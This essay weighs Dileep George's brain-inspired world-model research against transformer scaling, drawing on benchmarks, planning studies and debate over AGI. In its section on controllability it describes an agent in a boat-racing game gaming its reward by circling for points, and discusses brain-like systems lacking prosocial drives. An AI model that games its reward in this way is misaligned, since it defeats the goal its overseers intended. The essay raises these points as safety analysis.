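Rebinding also worked for unfamiliar words. After one sentence saying that nobody had found life on other "terras", the model used the word in a sentence about seven others that orbit the sun. The paper gives only five such examples, so it shows that the mechanism can work on English but not how reliably.

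The authors suspect that transformers do something similar, with their layers holding many templates and attention moving the prompt's contents into the slots. But they did not look for these templates inside a transformer. They say the main difference is that a CSCG changes some of its weights while a transformer does not, and they call this difference superficial.

If they are right, the gap between George's models and transformers is narrower than his criticism of scaling suggests, because ordinary training on text can produce reusable structure without anyone designing it. His case would then depend more on how much data each needs and how easily people can interpret the trained model. The CSCG also improved with size. On artificial text that mixed five topics, its accuracy when given longer examples rose from below 75% with 10 clones per word to above 95% with 50. Like the transformers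 in an earlier study, it failed on topics it had not trained on.

The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes mixed evidence about maps inside transformers. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Other transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet their internal maps contained impossible routes. A wrong map could go unnoticed until a closed road forced a detour. A CSCG handles that situation by planning again.

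### Planning at several levels

George's work at Astera continues in this direction. Lázaro-Gredilla's project is to build world models with hierarchical latent variables, which are hidden causes arranged in levels, from the broad features of a situation down to its details. Astera's *Neuro-AI* also asks how an agent can keep learning as its surroundings change, which of its many actions led to a rare reward, and what structures it needs to reason about things that did not happen. The group plans to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than AI. The page gives no results.

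Other researchers are pursuing the same aim with neural networks. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system that compresses each image into a list of numbers and plans with them. A high-level planner chooses a few large steps towards the goal, and a low-level planner finds the small actions to reach the first one. The system then plans again from its new position. This resembles planning by groups of rooms, but without a readable graph, so George's preference for hierarchy does not by itself favour his kind of model.

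Long-horizon planning with modern world models is still "fragile", according to a post on AIhub, partly because the search for good actions gets stuck on poor plans. General-purpose models have meanwhile improved at modelling and planning in unfamiliar environments, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in its standard set-up, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

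Graphs and deep learning can also work together. The original CSCG needed someone to convert each observation into a symbol such as "red". *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) reports a version that uses deep learning's gradient-based training to learn from raw images that never repeat exactly. In four environments, the active clone corresponded to the agent's true location 95% to 100% of the time, and the learned graph contained the whole map. In one environment, the researchers still had to choose the number of clones for each observation by hand.

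### Whether brain-like AI would be easier to control

George and colleagues expected CSCGs to produce representations that are "easy to interpret and manipulate". McCaleb makes a broader case for brain-inspired AI. He says nobody can reliably tell why today's models make their decisions, or keep the models' goals in line with human values in new circumstances, and he hopes principles from biology will help with both.

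The case for readability is good for small models. You can follow a planned route through the graph of a room, see where it goes wrong and remove a connection. In the list experiment, the 13 operations appeared as 13 loosely connected clusters. But the researchers could check these graphs because they already knew the room's layout and the list of operations, and nobody has a correct map of everything in a large body of text to check a graph against.

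A larger graph would be harder to read. A vocabulary of 50,000 words with 20 clones each would give a million clones and a trillion possible connections. Most of the connections would be unused, and an engineer could still trace the route behind any one prediction. But nobody could read the whole graph, and someone would have to infer what each clone meant from when it became active, much as researchers do with the units of a neural network. Clustering might help, as it did with the 16 rooms, but meanings overlap far more than rooms do. Astera also funds Simplex, a group building tools to uncover the internal structure of today's largest models. If Simplex succeeds, readability will be less of a reason to switch designs.

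Even a perfectly readable map would show only what a system predicts will happen, not the goal it pursues. In a CSCG, the user sets the goal and can change it, which fits George's wish, expressed on The Trajectory, to keep strong AI as a tool. But the same map would work equally well for planning toward a harmful goal, and most human goals are harder to specify than a square in a maze.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, thinks AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". He told Transformer that language models learn a rough version of human values from their training text, which gives developers a reasonable starting point. A system that learns entirely from its own experience has no such starting point and may pursue its reward in ways nobody intended. In an early OpenAI experiment, for example, an agent playing a boat-racing game drove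 in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

The CSCG learns to predict its observations and pursues only the goal a user gives it, so Marblestone's objection does not apply directly to it. The objection applies more strongly to what Astera wants to build, since an agent that learns continuously from rare rewards could learn to exploit them. George's approach does not rule out training on human text, which would address part of Marblestone's concern. But absorbing human values from text does not guarantee good behaviour, and Transformer describes the alignment of language models as far from solved.

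Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has studied the problem at Astera. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, he considers a scenario in which about 96% of the human brain runs learning algorithms and engineers reproduce them within decades. The engineers would still have to give such a machine prosocial motives, such as concern for other people. Byrnes traces human social instincts largely to the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old structures beneath the cortex. A machine that learned the way the cortex does could therefore still lack the drives that make most people care about one another.

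This weakens McCaleb's suggestion that brain-like systems would be more naturally aligned with people. Such systems might well divide the world into the same objects and places as we do, which would make their plans easier to follow. But RCN and the CSCG are models of the cortex and hippocampus, and neither includes anything like a social instinct. People have both a cortex and social instincts, and are still often hard to understand or control. Astera's *AI Safety* says a brain-like approach could turn out "significantly more or less risky" than the alternatives.

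## His case against relying on scale, and the evidence since

The case for building brain-like systems is much stronger if today's networks can't reach AGI without them. George thinks they can't. His statements and McCaleb's announcement add up to this argument:

- People learn continually, need few examples and can carry out plans that take months.
- Large neural networks do these things poorly.
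- Making the networks larger will not fix this.
- AGI therefore needs new architectures.

Hardly anyone disputes what people can do, so the argument turns on what networks can do and why they fall short.

George's main claim is that scaling alone will not reach AGI, which could be true even if every new model beats the last. Some other sceptics predict that larger models will stop improving, while others expect them to improve only with enormous amounts of data and computing power. As an invented example, suppose a model's error rate is proportional to *C*^(−0.1), where *C* is the computing power used in training. Each halving of the error rate then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing. More computing always reduces errors on this curve, but the curve doesn't show whether the remaining errors are the ones that matter for AGI.

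Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, suggests that returns to scale might diminish because a model first learns the common correlations in its training data, then more complex and rarer ones, which take more data to find. Beren calls such models "amortized approximators of the data distribution", which is close to George's account of networks that do the work of inference during training. But Beren adds that reinforcement learning changes this account.

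### What he said about GPT-3

George spoke to the Lex Fridman Podcast soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He hadn't tried it himself, but found the examples on Twitter intriguing. He complained that such models didn't keep track of the state of the world. They might describe going up a hill to reach a valley, or ignore the time a journey takes. He expected more data to make these mistakes rarer, but thought the underlying problem would remain, because the model couldn't run a simulation to check whether something was true.

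Fridman asked whether a much larger successor, forced to compress so much text, might end up with something like a world model. George compared it with the statistical models of English described by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. One of these picks each word based only on the previous word, while a better one uses the previous three. George said a transformer is far more sophisticated but still "a model of the text world".

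This comparison understates what transformers learn. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word sequences, so no table built from real text could cover them all. A model that predicts well from thousands of preceding words has to learn regularities, and some of those come from the world the text describes. For example, a small transformer learned the state of an Othello board from lists of moves.

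George also argued that text lacks the necessary information, because nobody writes down that walking forwards is easier than walking backwards, or that doctors wear underwear. He asked Fridman whether a nail that Sally pounded on the ceiling was horizontal or vertical. Fridman pictured the scene and said vertical. George granted that quick associations usually give the right answer to such questions, but said he could easily invent cases where they would fail.

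That objection is much weaker now. Even a text-only model can work out that doctors are people and that people wear underwear. Developers also no longer rely on text alone. They train models on images, and Transformer describes practice environments in which a model attempts coding or mathematics tasks, a program checks the answers, and the model adjusts and tries again.

His objection to the architecture has held up better. A transformer is feed-forward, meaning signals pass through its layers once, in one direction, for each word it produces. George wanted feedback, and models that could predict the effects of an action or reason about what would have happened otherwise. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the process loops even though each pass through the network does not. A hard problem can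 also get more computation than an easy one. The loop provides some of the feedback he wanted, though without the top-down connections he models on the cortex.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. It could learn in context, which Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, treated as learning to learn. If scale had produced that ability from plain text prediction, it might produce others. George took the ability seriously enough to co-write the 2023 paper that reproduced it in a CSCG.

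### The airship analogy

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, George published *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*. In the opening lines, available on Upcarta, he found it surprising that the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, burned as late as 1937, more than thirty years after the invention of heavier-than-air flight. A reader on Numenta's forum summarized the approach George was describing as "scale up, add power", with little need to care how natural flight works.

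In this analogy, birds stand for the brain, a larger gasbag for a larger model, and stronger engines for more computing power. Airship builders did without the principle by which a wing gets lift from moving air. Its counterpart in AI is how the cortex builds and uses a model of the world.

The physics supports George, because scaling did work for airships. Doubling every dimension of an airship gives it eight times the lift but only about four times the drag at the same speed. Going faster was difficult because the power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Builders could go on making larger and better airships without getting any closer to a jet. Alberto Santos-Dumont, who won a prize with an airship in 1901, said that driving one through the air was like trying to "push a candle through a brick wall", and by 1906 he was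 flying an aeroplane.

The analogy is weaker as a forecast. Nicholas Carlini, who used to find such arguments convincing, points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that physical laws explain why a balloon can't reach the moon, but "No such physical law exists for LLMs". George's alternative is also less proven than aeroplanes were in 1937, when they had been flying for decades. His models can read distorted letters and map small rooms. Developers also keep adding new training methods, memory and tools to transformers, whereas nobody could turn an airship into an aeroplane one part at a time.

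George does not dismiss the AI systems he compares to airships. He called their era exciting, and he told Fridman that "There is no dissing the usefulness" of systems like GPT-3. He also expected engineers to find ways to build many of the structures he wants into neural networks. The result could be a hybrid that its makers would still call a large language model. If such a system reached AGI, both he and the advocates of scale could say they had been right.

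### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against George's approach. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found that AI researchers had for decades repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

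Sutton argues not only that more computing power helps, but also that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation. He adds that building in knowledge takes up researchers' time and gives them a psychological stake in their approach. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* adds that they resist the lesson because building in knowledge feels satisfying. Computer vision is one of Sutton's examples. Early researchers treated it as a search for edges and other hand-chosen features, which the field later discarded. RCN, which models contours and surfaces separately, looks a lot like the kind of system he warns about.

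George's answer is to build in "Goldilocks" assumptions, such as the tendency of surfaces to be smooth, which are meant to hold for almost everything a person sees, whereas the opening moves stored in a chess program apply to only one game. He doesn't oppose scale either, since in his Bluesky remark about hardware he assumed that someone would find an algorithm worth scaling. The CSCG fits Sutton's advice quite well, since it relies on learning and search and improves with size. RCN's hand-designed parts are harder to defend on these grounds.

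George has some support from physics. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about the Bitter Lesson, quotes Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory that are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the right symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and said the Bitter Lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express. But George has to infer the brain's assumptions from anatomy and illusions, whereas physicists know their symmetries exactly, and if he gets an assumption wrong, more data may not correct it.

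McCaleb and Sutton both start from the scarcity of time but reach opposite conclusions. McCaleb worries that commercial money will trap the field in a local minimum, an approach that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. Sutton would reply that researchers have often left the main approach to look for a better one, and have usually failed.

### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm, and who would use it

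According to a Forbes profile of McCaleb, which QOSHE reposted as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), he and George bonded over their doubt that scaling transformers would produce AGI. McCaleb said transformers were probably doing only one part of what was needed, prediction, and that planning, decision-making and motivation were missing. George defended philanthropic funding, saying that core research problems remain and that start-ups have to worry about the next demo.

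Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes in January that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than one sweeping new idea. So he doesn't claim that scaling alone will be enough either. Demis Hassabis put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to Transformer. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. The labs are already looking for new ideas, so George disagrees with them mostly about how big the missing ideas are and whether the brain is the best place to look for them.

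Recent progress supports Altman's view. Developers extended what transformers could do, without replacing them, by having them reason before answering, learn in practice environments and keep notes. George could reply that these additions are patches and that a system designed around a world model would need far fewer of them, but nobody has built one at a large enough scale to test this.

Scott Alexander grants the sceptics their new paradigm and asks how much time it would buy. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. One version gives the probability that the next paradigm arrives within *s* years, when *t* years have passed since the last, as

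P = s / (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so there is an even chance of an advance that large within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

He argues that the new paradigm would then spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the labs now have the computers. If progress stalled, they would try existing proposals until one worked.

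Alexander's argument about timing is weaker than his claim about fast adoption. By the same formula, there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, and a rule based on age alone can't distinguish a field on the verge of a discovery from one that is stuck. The adoption claim assumes that the new method would suit the labs' chips and data, but a system that learned mainly by acting in the physical world might need experience that nobody has collected. Still, Astera plans to publish its research openly, so a success there would be easy to copy. Alexander's argument doesn't contradict George's view of what AGI requires. It is mainly a reason not to conclude that AGI must be far off if George is right.

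### What GPT-6 Astra has changed

In 2020 George said that an AGI should do experiments, form hypotheses and revise them based on the results. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this by putting a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. AGI Society adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

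The adapter around the model let it keep its own train of thought, as a person playing the game would. It didn't work out any rules or choose any moves, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits this software with the higher figure. The 37-point gap shows how much continuous memory matters, as George has long argued, but also that OpenAI could provide it without a new brain-like design.

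Astra's notes are even more relevant to George's argument. In one environment, it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched each operation to a control. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The result also supports George's argument, because Astra did well by building an explicit model that a person can read. But Astra built that model itself, without being given the object labels that Schema Networks needed. Marcus also regretted that outsiders know so little about how Astra works. It is therefore unclear whether scaling alone was enough or Astra's success also depended on other changes.

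George's case on planning has weakened considerably. *Transformer* reported in July 2026 that models could do many long, complicated tasks without supervision, though often not reliably. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, that a language model is a dense net that always has holes and can't produce truly new ideas.

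The evidence on data efficiency is mixed. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, more than 100,000 times as far. As with the five-year-old who reads CAPTCHAs, the comparison overstates the person's advantage, and Waymo's total includes miles driven long after its cars became competent. But the gap is so large that correcting for this probably wouldn't close it.

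Once trained, though, Astra needed less experience of a new game than most people. George's CSCG followed a similar pattern, learning its first map slowly and then reusing it quickly.

Developers can also train a transformer on much less data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half, on about a thousand puzzles from an earlier and easier version of the benchmark. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles, more than many large language models, but people find these puzzles easy, and it scored only 7% on the next version. So some of the waste comes from how developers train transformers, and would not by itself justify abandoning the architecture.

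George's criticism remains strongest on continual learning. He told Fridman that a mind needs two kinds of memory, one for general patterns and one for events that happen only once. He suggested that the hippocampus stores each event as a series of pointers into the cortex's general model, so that a new situation can call up a similar old one. A language model can use saved notes for part of that job, but its weights stay fixed once training ends, so its general knowledge doesn't change however many games it plays.

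Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw a sign of this weakness in the labs' spending. They were paying to train specific office skills into models in advance, such as making PowerPoint slides, which would be unnecessary if a model could learn on the job as a new employee does. His essay came out nine months before Astra, but even with better notes, changing what a model knows still requires retraining it.

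Open-ended work is harder to judge. A program can check a proof or tell whether a game has been won, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning, but nothing comparable can check whether a manager made a wise decision. *Transformer* reported that models still struggled when there was no clear right answer. On the day Astra's results came out, Marcus guessed that it would too. Its published scores are uneven even on tasks with checkable results. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 57.9% on one of command-line work.

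Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI, and ARC Prize warns that a near-perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI. To count as AGI by George's definition, Astra would also need the common sense to know how to behave in every kind of new situation, and games with fixed rules are a narrow sample of those. George made his remarks to Forbes five months before Astra's release, so they don't show whether its results have changed his mind.
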